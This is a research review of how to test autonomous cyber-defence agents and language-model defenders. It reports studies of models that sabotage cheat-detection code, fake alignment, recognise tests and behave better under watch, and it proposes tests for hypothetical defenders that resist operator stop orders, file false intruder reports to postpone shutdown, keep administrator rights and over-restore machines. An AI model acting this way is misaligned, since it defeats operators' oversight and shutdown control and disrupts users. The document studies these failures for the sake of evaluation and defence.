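Better transfer methods would make habits easier to predict, but they could also preserve the bad ones. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) reports that attack policies moved between two very different simulators won no games with hand-made translations of their observations. After the researchers added a learned step that aligned the two simulators' observations, the policies won all 20 test games. A similar step for defenders would presumably carry over needless restorations along with useful skills, since both depend on how the policy processes its observations.

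### Attackers the defender has not met

Defenders also do much worse against some new attackers, though a lower score alone doesn't show that a defender has overfitted. Rice and colleagues tested the two public CAGE 4 defenders, KEEP and H-MARL, against a modified attacker that takes full control of machines faster and spends more of its time disrupting them. KEEP's loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points per episode, and H-MARL's rose from 136 to 843. Any defender would have lost some of those extra points, because the new attacker does more damage.

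Tests against weaker attackers give clearer evidence, because a defender with sound general habits should lose fewer points against them. King and colleagues slowed down the two CAGE 2 attackers by making them do nothing on half of their turns. The graph-based defender then lost half as many points against one of them, but the winner of the CAGE 2 competition lost up to 21 times as many as before. The winner chooses between two specialist policies after judging which attacker it faces, and the slower pace led it to choose the wrong one.

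The Apple researchers found a milder version of the same problem. They altered an attacker so that it sometimes wasted turns breaking into machines it already held. A defender that did nothing lost 18 per cent fewer points against this attacker than against the original, yet five of the six trained defenders lost between 11 and 65 per cent more. The trained defenders still did far better than the simple scripts, so they had learned something useful as well as habits tied to one opponent.

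How robust a defender becomes by training against a learning attacker depends largely on how the attacker learns. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to adapt an attacker to each of four CAGE 4 defenders, and the defenders' losses rose by 628 per cent on average. An attacker that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning raised them by only 36 per cent, and one defender did better against it than against the standard script. A defender could therefore train for a long time against an attacker that learns poorly and still be fragile.

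The graph-based defender from King and colleagues had the largest rise in losses in this experiment, from 202 to 2,084 points. Its ability to handle a new network layout did not protect it from a new kind of opponent. Testers need to vary layout and opponent separately, and to look at actions as well as scores. Against the standard attacker, KEEP makes nearly 80 restorations per episode, which account for 41 per cent of its loss. Without the same breakdown for a new attacker, a tester can't tell whether a worse score comes from restoring too much or too little.

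### From a simulator to a virtual network

An experiment in Sweden did separate the two. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator and then ran them on 37 virtual machines, which an automated tool attacked for two hours at a time. The defender could power off a machine or disconnect it from the network. It could not reverse either action, so one mistake could keep adding penalties until the end of the game.

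The researchers trained one version of the defender with only accurate alerts, and another in which each type of alert had a 1 per cent chance of being false and a 1 per cent chance of going missing. They also wrote a simple rule that responds to every alert, and asked five people with experience of reading security logs to do the defender's job. The table shows average costs against an attacker that headed straight for the payroll server.

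| Defender | Disruption, no users | Disruption, with users | Damage from attack, with users | Total, with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 2,883 | 2,883 |
| Responds to every alert | 3,790 | 8,046 | 1,479 | 9,525 |
| Trained on accurate alerts | 5,491 | 11,770 | 1,435 | 13,205 |
| Trained with false alerts | 1,541 | 4,157 | 1,655 | 5,812 |
| People (three participants) | – | 815 | 2,141 | 2,956 |

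This is the most direct evidence that a defender trained in a simulator can keep causing needless disruption outside it. Alerts were accurate in training, so responding to every sign of an attack was reasonable. On the virtual network, simulated employees set off false alerts by sending emails and logging in remotely, and the defender kept shutting machines down. With these users present, it caused 11,770 points of disruption while reducing the attacker's damage by 1,448 points. That is about 8 points of disruption for every point of damage prevented, compared with about 1.1 for the human defenders.

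Training with false alerts helped a great deal. The defender trained this way waited on 94 per cent of its turns, compared with 85 per cent for the one trained on accurate alerts. But the disruption it caused still rose to 2.7 times its previous level when users were present, a larger proportional increase than the other trained defender's. One likely reason is that its training included too few false alerts. The researchers measured an average false-alert rate of 1.7 per cent on the virtual network without users and 3.3 per cent with them.

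Doing nothing beat every automated defender against this attacker, but that result depends on the attacker and on the penalties the researchers assigned. Against a second attacker that explored more of the network, with users present, doing nothing lost 10,875 points, the defender trained with false alerts lost 8,597, and human defenders lost an average of 2,875. Only two people faced this attacker, so their average is a rough guide.

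Neither attacker learned, and the bad habit came from how the simulator represented alerts. Self-play would not have corrected it, because a better attacker doesn't make the simulator's alerts less accurate. Training in a more realistic environment helps with such gaps but doesn't remove them all. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) describes a defender trained on real software with simulated users, against two kinds of scripted attacker. The defender sometimes used up both of its decoys in the first 30 steps. When the attacker then moved to a second machine, the defender could recover only by taking an action that disrupted users. The researchers did not test the defender on a production network or against attackers that learn.

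### Learning the wrong goal

The Swedish defender may have had the right goal but been wrong about how often alerts are true. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to correct, because better information would not change what the policy pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, using a simple video game called CoinRun.

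In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which earned the same reward in training as going to the coin.

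To distinguish this from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's behaviour. Let τ be the record of what the agent did. One explanation is that the agent was pursuing some reward, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule with no goal behind it. Goal misgeneralisation means that the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and that, on average,

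p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

so that pursuing a goal explains the behaviour better than following a fixed rule. Calculating these probabilities is impractical for a large neural network, so in practice researchers propose a likely wrong goal and test whether it predicts what the agent does.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so success rates can hide the problem. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. A cyber defender could similarly restore the right machine more than half the time because it restores so many.

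In another game from the same researchers, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was sensible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. A language-model defender trained where passwords were scarce might similarly learn to collect them, and keep collecting after it had all the access it needed.

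### Why a more varied attacker may not help

The CoinRun agents trained on computer-generated levels that differed greatly from one another, but the coin was always in the same position. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents became much better at going to it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

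In self-play, a learning attacker can produce a long series of new attacks, but some features of the training game stay the same. In CAGE 4, for example, training against thousands of different attackers could not correct a defender that treats every contact with a decoy as an intrusion. The game has no harmless contacts with decoys, so a designer would have to add them.

How many varied levels to add is uncertain. In one maze game, the reward was a piece of cheese that was at first always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually let the cheese appear further from the corner, but the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule, and a designer has to test each suspected wrong goal separately.

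### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour in language models

A small policy trained in CAGE can carry over only what it learned about networks. A language model already knows a great deal about how people behave, including malicious people, and training can change which of these behaviours it follows. Betley and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, such as recommendations that AI should rule over humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers.

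In a comparison set of training examples, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. The harm seems to have come from learning to act as an assistant that betrays its user, not from the flawed code alone.

Carry-over matters most when one model plays both attacker and defender, because it then gets a lot of practice at breaking into machines. If the training prompts present this as an authorised exercise, the result from the security class suggests that the practice need not change the model's other behaviour. If they present the attacker as a criminal, or give no reason for the attack, the risk is probably higher. The comparison is imperfect, since Betley and colleagues trained their models to imitate written examples, while self-play rewards a model for what it achieves. A language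 model trained only as a defender would be less likely to change in this way, because its training consists mostly of helping the network's owner.

### When a model learns to cheat

A defender could still learn to earn reward by cheating, and this can affect its behaviour more widely. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early so that it reported success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where these tricks worked.

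The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave worse on tests unrelated to programming rewards. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to be aligned in about half of its responses. It had not been trained to do either. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. A tester who only interviewed a cyber defender could therefore miss the problem.

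As with the insecure code, the effect depended on how the training prompt framed the behaviour. When the prompt told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much, but its misalignment on other evaluations fell by at least three-quarters. This is an easy precaution for anyone who trains a language-model defender in a flawed simulator, but it doesn't reduce the cheating itself. A defender that had learned to close vulnerabilities by deleting the services that contained them would still delete services.

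The researchers made cheating unusually easy to learn by describing the tricks to the model and choosing tasks where they worked, so the 12 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often an ordinary cyber defender would sabotage anything. Some reward failures are also less obvious than cheating. A defender that restores too many machines because the penalty for doing so is too low may have no reason to treat this as breaking a rule.

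### Self-play that made models safer

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. Liu and colleagues had a single language model play both attacker and defender. The attacker wrote prompts designed to get a harmful answer, the defender answered them, and another model judged the result. The attacker improved as the defender did, much as in self-play for cyber defence.

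The defender became harder to manipulate. The researchers report a 65.5 per cent improvement on one benchmark of manipulative prompts over a defender trained against a fixed attacker. The attacker also produced more varied attacks than one trained against a fixed defender. This sort of training may make a model start refusing harmless requests, much as a cyber defender might disrupt systems needlessly. Letting the model plan privately before it wrote its prompt or answer reduced these refusals.

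This is a good reason to doubt that practising as an attacker must corrupt a model's behaviour as a defender. But the training rewarded the defender for safe answers, which the benchmarks also measured. The CAGE rewards don't depend on honesty or obedience to an operator, so facing a stronger attacker doesn't train the defender to be more honest or obedient.

Safety is also easier to achieve in the game than in network defence, because a model in a conversation can always give a safe answer by refusing. Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, the defender will answer any prompt safely. A network defender that refuses to act lets the intruder carry on, and one that shuts everything down harms the users. The benchmarks tested answers to prompts, so they provide no evidence about how the model would behave with administrator rights, or whether it would accept an order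 to stop.

### Competition that leaves the weights unchanged

A language model's behaviour can also change during a game without any training. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had groups of three models play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or take advantage of the others. Each game had five rounds, with a short conversation before every decision. Before and after each game, the researchers asked one player yes-or-no questions about its traits. Four of the traits were antisocial, including Machiavellianism and the belief that the end justifies the means.

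The table shows the average change in the four antisocial scores, in percentage points. In the first column, all three players had the same neutral instructions. In the second, one opponent was told to be benevolent and the other to win by any means, including lying. The third column adds a reminder of the player's own instructions on every turn.

| Model | Neutral opponents | One benevolent, one malicious | Same, with reminders |
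|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 | +33.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +10.5 | +35.0 | +42.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −7.8 | −6.5 | +8.5 |

Two of the models gave clearly more antisocial answers after competing, and a malicious opponent made this worse. The other two either hardly changed or became less antisocial. The games lack a comparison with an equally long conversation without competition, which might also have shifted the answers. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the instructions said that the player with the lowest score would be shut down, so some of the effect could come from that threat.

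Chang and colleagues were surprised that reminders made the antisocial shift worse. A simple explanation is that the instructions began by telling the model it was "a competitive game player", so every reminder stressed competition again. A second kind of reminder, which added statements of the model's own cooperative values, removed most of the shift in DeepSeek and much of it in Llama. However, the researchers took these statements from the same collection as the test questions, so the model may partly have been repeating what it had just read. The questions also don't show whether it would have treated anyone differently.

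None of this changed the models' weights, unlike the training El and Zou used to make models more persuasive. The shift lasts only while the conversation is in the model's context, so an operator could remove it by restarting the defender with an empty context after each incident. Restarting is less convenient during a long incident, because the new copy needs to know what the attacker has already done. Giving it a short factual record would be safer than giving it the full exchange with the attacker, which might bring the shift back.

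## Testing a defender before deployment

A tester who looks only at a defender's average score will miss most of these habits. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, gives the example of a defender that locks every account. It can score well under a badly designed reward and still be worthless. The simplest remedy is to record what the defender does. Testers need more elaborate tests to find out why it acts that way, what a skilled attacker could provoke it to do, and whether self-play caused the behavior.

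### Logs of actions and harm

The workshop experts consulted by Hicks and colleagues recommend tracking which hosts are attacked, how often and how, where the defender acts most, and how often it takes each available action. These measurements come from the simulator's record of the network, so they do not depend on the reward function.

Claypoole and colleagues tested two CAGE 2 entries, from the teams Cardiffuni (first place) and Mindrake (third). They ran each defender for 9,000 episodes, 1,000 for each combination of three attackers and three game lengths, and saved the true state of 12 machines before each move. When the attacker and defender acted on different machines in the same step, the researchers could tell which agent had caused a change.

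Cardiffuni scored only slightly better than Mindrake against the two active attackers, but the logs show that the two defended very differently. Mindrake relied mainly on decoys. About 56 per cent of Cardiffuni's actions were Removes, and fewer than one in a hundred of those targeted a machine where the attacker had the limited access that Remove can clear. A wasted Remove loses no points in CAGE 2, so training did little to discourage it. Claypoole and colleagues point out that Remove can disrupt users on a real network.

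For both defenders, 65 to 70 per cent of Restores were used on machines where the attacker had only limited access, so Remove would have worked just as well. The defenders could not see the true state, so this alone does not show that they were aggressive. But under the CAGE 2 reward, trying Remove first is the better choice, even on a server, unless the attacker is more likely than not to have full control. Since the attacker had full control of at most 35 per cent of the restored machines, many of these Restores were probably poor choices even for maximising reward. This suggests that the defenders had not finished learning when to use each action.

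The same logs include the test with Sleep, the attacker that does nothing. Both defenders scored exactly 0, the maximum, so neither restored a single machine in its 3,000 episodes. Their heavy restoring was therefore a response to attacks. This is encouraging, but Sleep is an easy test. The teams may have prepared for it, since it was one of the competition's three attackers, and Sleep sets off no alerts. The defenders that Nyberg and colleagues ran on a virtual network did most of their needless damage when ordinary users set off alerts.

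To judge a response to a false alert, a tester has to know what the defender could see. *CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents a tool that shows, for any step, the defender's view of the network beside the network's true state, along with both sides' actions. This lets a tester distinguish a defender misled by a false alert from one that acts without any alert. The tool works only after training has finished, and its developers tested it only with CybORG.

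A log should also record who was using each machine, how much work they lost, and whether a milder response would have been enough. The tester can check the last point by replaying the game. If the defender restored a machine at step 140, the tester copies the simulator's state at that step, uses Remove instead, and sees whether the intruder is gone.

Replays and true states exist only in a simulator. For the same reason, Bates and colleagues recommend their measure of compromised machines for evaluation and reward design but not for live use. Logs also cover only the situations that arose, so if nobody ordered a defender to stop, its log contains no evidence about how it would respond.

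### A matched test

A tester can find out what a defender is responding to by putting it in the same situation several times and changing one thing. The test below is an illustration, not a published experiment. CAGE 4 would need an operator and a stop order that the defender can observe. It would also need three new actions: Guard, which prevents anyone or anything from shutting the defender down; a status report to the operator; and a way to take and return administrator rights.

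The tester saves a moment when the defender's zone contains no intruder, then continues the game from there in four ways.

| Version | What happens next | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction | An intruder breaks in and tries to shut the defender down | Use Guard and remove the intruder |
| Operator stop | An authenticated order announces that the defender will stop in five steps | Report accurately and stop |
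| Harmless fault | A warning announces that a software fault will stop the defender in five steps | Use Guard if it helps, and leave users' machines alone |
| No adversary | Nothing happens | Keep monitoring |

The stop and the fault should keep the defender out of action for the same length of time and lower its score equally. The defender then has the same incentive to avoid the interruption in both versions, so any difference in behaviour must come from the interruption's cause. In the operator-stop version, the operator also postpones the stop if the defender reports an active intruder, which gives the defender a reason to make a false report.

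| Tendency | Difference that would indicate it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Restores or blocks healthy machines after the fault warning, but not when nothing happens | The warning looks like an attack alert in the defender's observation |
| Deception | Reports an intruder that does not exist before an operator stop, but reports accurately before a fault | A user set off a false alert in one version and not in the other |
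| Resource grabbing | Takes administrator rights during the eviction attempt and still holds them long after the intruder has gone, unlike in the version with no adversary | It has never learned to return them |
| Resistance to interruption | Uses Guard against the operator's stop far more often than when nothing happens | It could not verify the order |

Suppose the tester runs all four versions from 200 saved moments, and the defender uses Guard in 90 per cent of evictions, 60 per cent of operator stops, 55 per cent of faults and 2 per cent of the runs where nothing happens. No operator should accept the rate for operator stops. But the similar rate for faults suggests that the defender tries to keep running whatever the threat, and has not learned to make an exception for its operator.

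The difference between 60 and 55 per cent could easily be chance. Suppose the defender used Guard only against the operator in 30 of the moments, only against the fault in 20, and did the same thing in both cases in the rest. If the cause of the interruption made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 20 per cent of the time. If the defender had used Guard in only 5 per cent of faults, the tester could conclude that it was singling out the operator's orders. The tester would then check whether something in training had rewarded this.

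The defender would need some practice with all these signals during training. Even then, a small neural network receives the stop order as one or two numbers in its observation, and it may respond differently if the real order arrives in another form. The test also covers only the moments that the tester thought to save, and a skilled attacker may be able to create much worse ones.

### Learning attackers as testers

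A tester can train an attacker to look for the situations instead of choosing them by hand. The best-known demonstration is in the board game Go. In 2022 the strongest publicly available Go program was KataGo, which had learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) kept KataGo fixed and trained attackers solely to beat it. The attackers won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and training them took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

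"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes agents trained to beat KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play. Even amateurs could beat these agents, but the agents beat KataGo by exploiting weaknesses that its own training had never exposed. This is good evidence that training a defender by self-play does not guarantee robustness, even when the defender is extremely strong by ordinary measures.

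The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). The researchers then gave KataGo a fixed rule that blocked this attack and trained a new attacker against the repaired version. The new attacker found a different weakness and won all 1,048 test games without search. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move. This second weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. A tester who repairs a defender should therefore train a new attacker against the repaired version, because repeating the old attack only tests whether the repair blocks that attack.

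*Trident*, by Masukawa and colleagues, applied the same idea to CAGE 4. The table shows the average number of points each defender lost per 500-step episode.

| Defender | Standard attacker | Attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning | Trident | Increase with Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | 202 | 311 | 2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL3 | 133 | 272 | 850 | 541% |
| H-MARL4 | 941 | 315 | 2,242 | 138% |
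| MARL | 171 | 262 | 1,717 | 903% |

These figures measure lost reward, so they do not show the share of episodes in which an attack succeeded. The percentages also depend heavily on how well each defender did initially. H-MARL4's loss grew by the smallest percentage, but it lost 1,301 additional points, compared with 717 for H-MARL3.

The ordinary learning attacker looks weak in CAGE 4, but it did at least as well as Trident in Cyberwheel, the study's other simulator. The defender there scored 4,575 points against the standard attacker, 36 against Trident and −66 against the ordinary learning attacker. A tester who used only the ordinary learning attacker would have badly underestimated the danger in CAGE 4, but not in Cyberwheel.

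Trident's attacker earned reward for progress such as gaining full control of a machine or disrupting a service, not for finding aggression or deception in the defenders. The published scores do not show whether the defenders restored too much or too little. To search for needless disruption, a tester could run an attacker in an isolated simulator and reward it for the work that users lose through the defender's unnecessary actions. That reward would give the attacker an incentive to find false alarms that provoke the defender, whereas a zero-sum reward may give it little incentive to do so.

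If such an attacker succeeds, the tester knows that the weakness exists but not how often it would matter in normal use. If it fails, a better attacker might still succeed. Wang and colleagues explain that a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

### Isolating the effect of self-play

All these tests can reveal a bad habit without showing that self-play caused it. To establish the cause, researchers need to compare defenders trained identically except for their opponents.

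McFadden and colleagues made part of this comparison in MiniCAGE with two scripted attackers. B-line heads straight for the operational server, while Meander tries to compromise the whole network on the way. The table shows the points defenders lost.

| Trained against | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | 19.0 | 104.1 | 61.4 |
| Meander | 79.0 | 61.0 | 70.2 |
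| A mixture | 40.2 | 79.2 | 60.2 |

Training against a mixture of the two attackers avoided the worst failures, but on the mixed test it scored only 1.2 points higher than training against B-line alone, well within the uncertainty. The defenders trained on the mixture had already faced both attackers in training, so the experiment does not show how they would handle a new one. Neither attacker learned, and the researchers measured only reward.

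*GPT-Red* (2026) compares language-model defenders trained against three kinds of opponent: fixed models, fixed models that could try attacks on the defender and refine them, and models that learned alongside the defenders in self-play. Self-play produced the fastest improvement and the best final resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. That is a security benefit, but an operator cannot tell from these results whether self-play made the defenders more aggressive or less willing to stop.

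A full comparison for cyber defenders could use four groups.

| Group | Opponent during training |
|---|---|
| Scripted | One attacker with fixed rules |
| Varied | A mixture of many scripted attackers |
| Replayed | Attackers saved from another defender's self-play, in their original order |
| Learning | An attacker that trains against this particular defender |

Every group would have the same network, reward, algorithm and number of training steps, and would then face the same matched tests and unfamiliar attackers. If the varied group behaved differently from the scripted one, variety would be the likely cause. A difference between the varied and replayed groups would suggest an effect of something learned attackers do that scripts don't. The replayed and learning groups face attackers produced in the same way, but only the learning group's attacker adapts to the defender it is playing,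 so a difference between those two groups would be the clearest sign of an effect specific to self-play. Hemberg and colleagues' extension of CAGE 4, which lets both sides adapt, would be a natural starting point.

Suppose the learning group restores more machines than the other groups in the final tests. All the groups face the same attackers there, so a stronger opponent cannot explain the difference. The additional restorations may be worthwhile if they also stop more attacks, but otherwise they are needless disruption.

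Each group needs many defenders, because training the same program twice from different random starting points, or seeds, can produce quite different behaviour. Running one defender for more episodes does not solve this. The table shows the smallest difference between two groups that researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It is based on an assumed standard deviation of 8 needless restorations per episode between training runs.

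| Training runs per group | Detectable difference in restorations per episode |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 |
| 20 | 7 |
| 50 | 4.5 |

McFadden and colleagues recommend at least 5 runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. They found that 44 of the 66 papers they reviewed paid too little attention to variation between runs. Their review left out systems with several learning agents. A self-play comparison may need more runs than they recommend because the opponent's training adds more randomness.

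This takes a lot of computing time but is feasible. Bates and colleagues trained 25 defenders for each of many settings, which took about 1,478 processor-days including preliminary experiments and repeats. The answer would hold only for the game, reward and algorithm the researchers used. For example, a different penalty for Restore could change which group restores the most.

### How much a clean record proves

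Suppose a defender completes 100 test episodes without once ignoring a stop order. If it ignores orders in a fraction p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of episodes. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, known as the 95 per cent upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

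| Episodes without a bad event | 95 per cent upper bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) counts how often an attacker disrupts a CybORG network and averages the result over 100 episodes. This average is useful for comparing common events, but 100 episodes are too few to assess rare, serious failures. A defender with no such failures in 100 episodes could still have an average failure rate of one in 34. At that rate, an organisation with 20 incidents a day could expect a failure about every 40 hours. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the equivalent interval is about 17 days.

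The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. McFadden and colleagues trained some defenders to move before the attacker in each step. In testing, these defenders lost 17.2 points when they moved first and 72.7 points when the attacker moved first. A thousand clean episodes with one move order would therefore not establish the bound for the other. Bates and colleagues recommend randomising the order by default.

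It also matters whether the operator will deploy the same defender that passed the test. A thousand test episodes with one defender cover only one training run. If researchers trained 25 defenders and found no bad habit in any of them, up to 11 per cent of future training runs could still produce a defender with one. That risk makes little difference to an operator who installs one of the tested defenders, but a company that trains a new defender for every customer would have to test each one.

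The bound can be almost meaningless against an attacker that learns. A failure that occurs in one random episode out of 10,000 might occur in nearly every episode once an attacker learns how to trigger it. KataGo very rarely lost to human players, but it lost almost every game to an opponent that knew its weakness. Random testing therefore helps assess the risk of accidents, but assessing the risk from a determined intruder requires using attackers that learn to search for failures.

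### Questionnaires for language-model defenders

Testers can also ask a language model how it would behave, which takes far less work than building a network and attacking it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are a poor guide to what the model does when it has real tools.

A test can present the same situation in two ways. In a questionnaire, the model reads that a retrained version will replace it tomorrow and that it has the means to copy itself, and then has to say whether it would. A working agent would instead receive a cheerful email announcing the upgrade, mixed in with other office material such as colleagues' lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a folder of instructions. Without being asked to choose, it would have to notice that the email matters, and it could respond with any command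 its tools allow.

A tester who uses a questionnaire to predict a model's behaviour has to assume that the model's answers match what it would do with tools, and that its behaviour in a few situations predicts its behaviour in many others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think the first assumption is especially neglected. They concede that their case against it is preliminary and that the question is still open.

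In Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, the retrained model behaved well in conversation but not in some agentic tasks. This supports the concern that a model's behavior in conversation may not predict its behavior in agentic work. A cyber defender might likewise say it will obey every stop order, then overlook one that arrives among 300 alerts, or disregard one because it judges the incident too urgent to abandon.

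Questionnaires can still help a tester decide what to test further. If a model's answers indicate that it would ignore an operator during an attack, it clearly needs more testing, but reassuring answers are weak evidence that it would obey. The small neural networks in most CAGE defenders cannot answer questions, so the method applies only to language models.

### Audits and internal probes

An audit for hidden objectives checks whether a model is pursuing a goal it does not disclose. Auditors might read its incident transcripts, search its training data, and vary who benefits from an action to see whether the model's choice changes. For example, if a defender keeps leaving a spare administrator account on the network, they could check whether it still does so when the account would be useless to it.

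The auditors also need to know how good they are at finding such objectives. One way to measure this is to train some copies of the defender to pursue a hidden objective, mix them with ordinary copies, and ask the auditors to identify the altered ones. Azarm and colleagues ran a simpler check when they prompted models to seek power and confirmed that their test detected this. Even if the auditors identified all five altered copies in a trial, their true detection rate could still be as low as 55 per cent. A deliberately planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

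A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether some property is present, such as falsehood in a report the model is writing. To train a probe for falsehood, researchers need examples they have labelled as true or false. The probe may instead learn to detect something that merely accompanies falsehood in those examples, such as hesitant wording.

False alarms are also a problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of false reports and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. If one report in 1,000 is false, only about 9 per cent of the reports it flags will be false. The probe is accurate enough to choose reports for an investigator to check against the logs, but neither a flag nor the absence of one proves whether a defender lied. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that researchers do not yet understand models' internals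 well enough to base rigorous safety evaluations on them.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave better because it can tell it is being tested. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list this as one reason behaviour may not carry over from one situation to another. A model could recognise a simulated company by machine names taken from a public benchmark, staff who never write an ordinary email, or an attack that begins two minutes after the defender starts work.

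If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, then

observed rate of misbehaviour = true rate × (1 − share of tests it recognises)

Suppose a defender would ignore 5 per cent of stop orders in real use, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and obeys every order in those. It would ignore only 1 per cent of orders in testing, and would have a 37 per cent chance of obeying all the orders in 100 tests. The statistical bound of 3 per cent would then be too low, because the tests did not represent real use.

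Testers can make it harder for the defender to recognise a test by replaying records of real incidents on a copy of the operator's own network, with its usual clutter and the same stop mechanism the operator would use in an emergency. They can also run matched versions of a test, with the prompt describing the work as an exercise in one and as live in the other. If the defender obeys stop orders in the exercise but ignores them in the version it takes to be live, its good test results are not a reason to trust it. Testers learn less if it behaves the same in both, because it may have recognised both as tests.

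Small neural networks cannot recognise a test, but their test results can be similarly misleading. A defender may respond to a quirk of the simulator, such as an alert that always arrives one step after an attack, and behave differently on a computer network without that quirk. To detect this, the tester has to vary the timing of the alerts and see whether the defender's behaviour changes, since hiding the signs of a test would not help.
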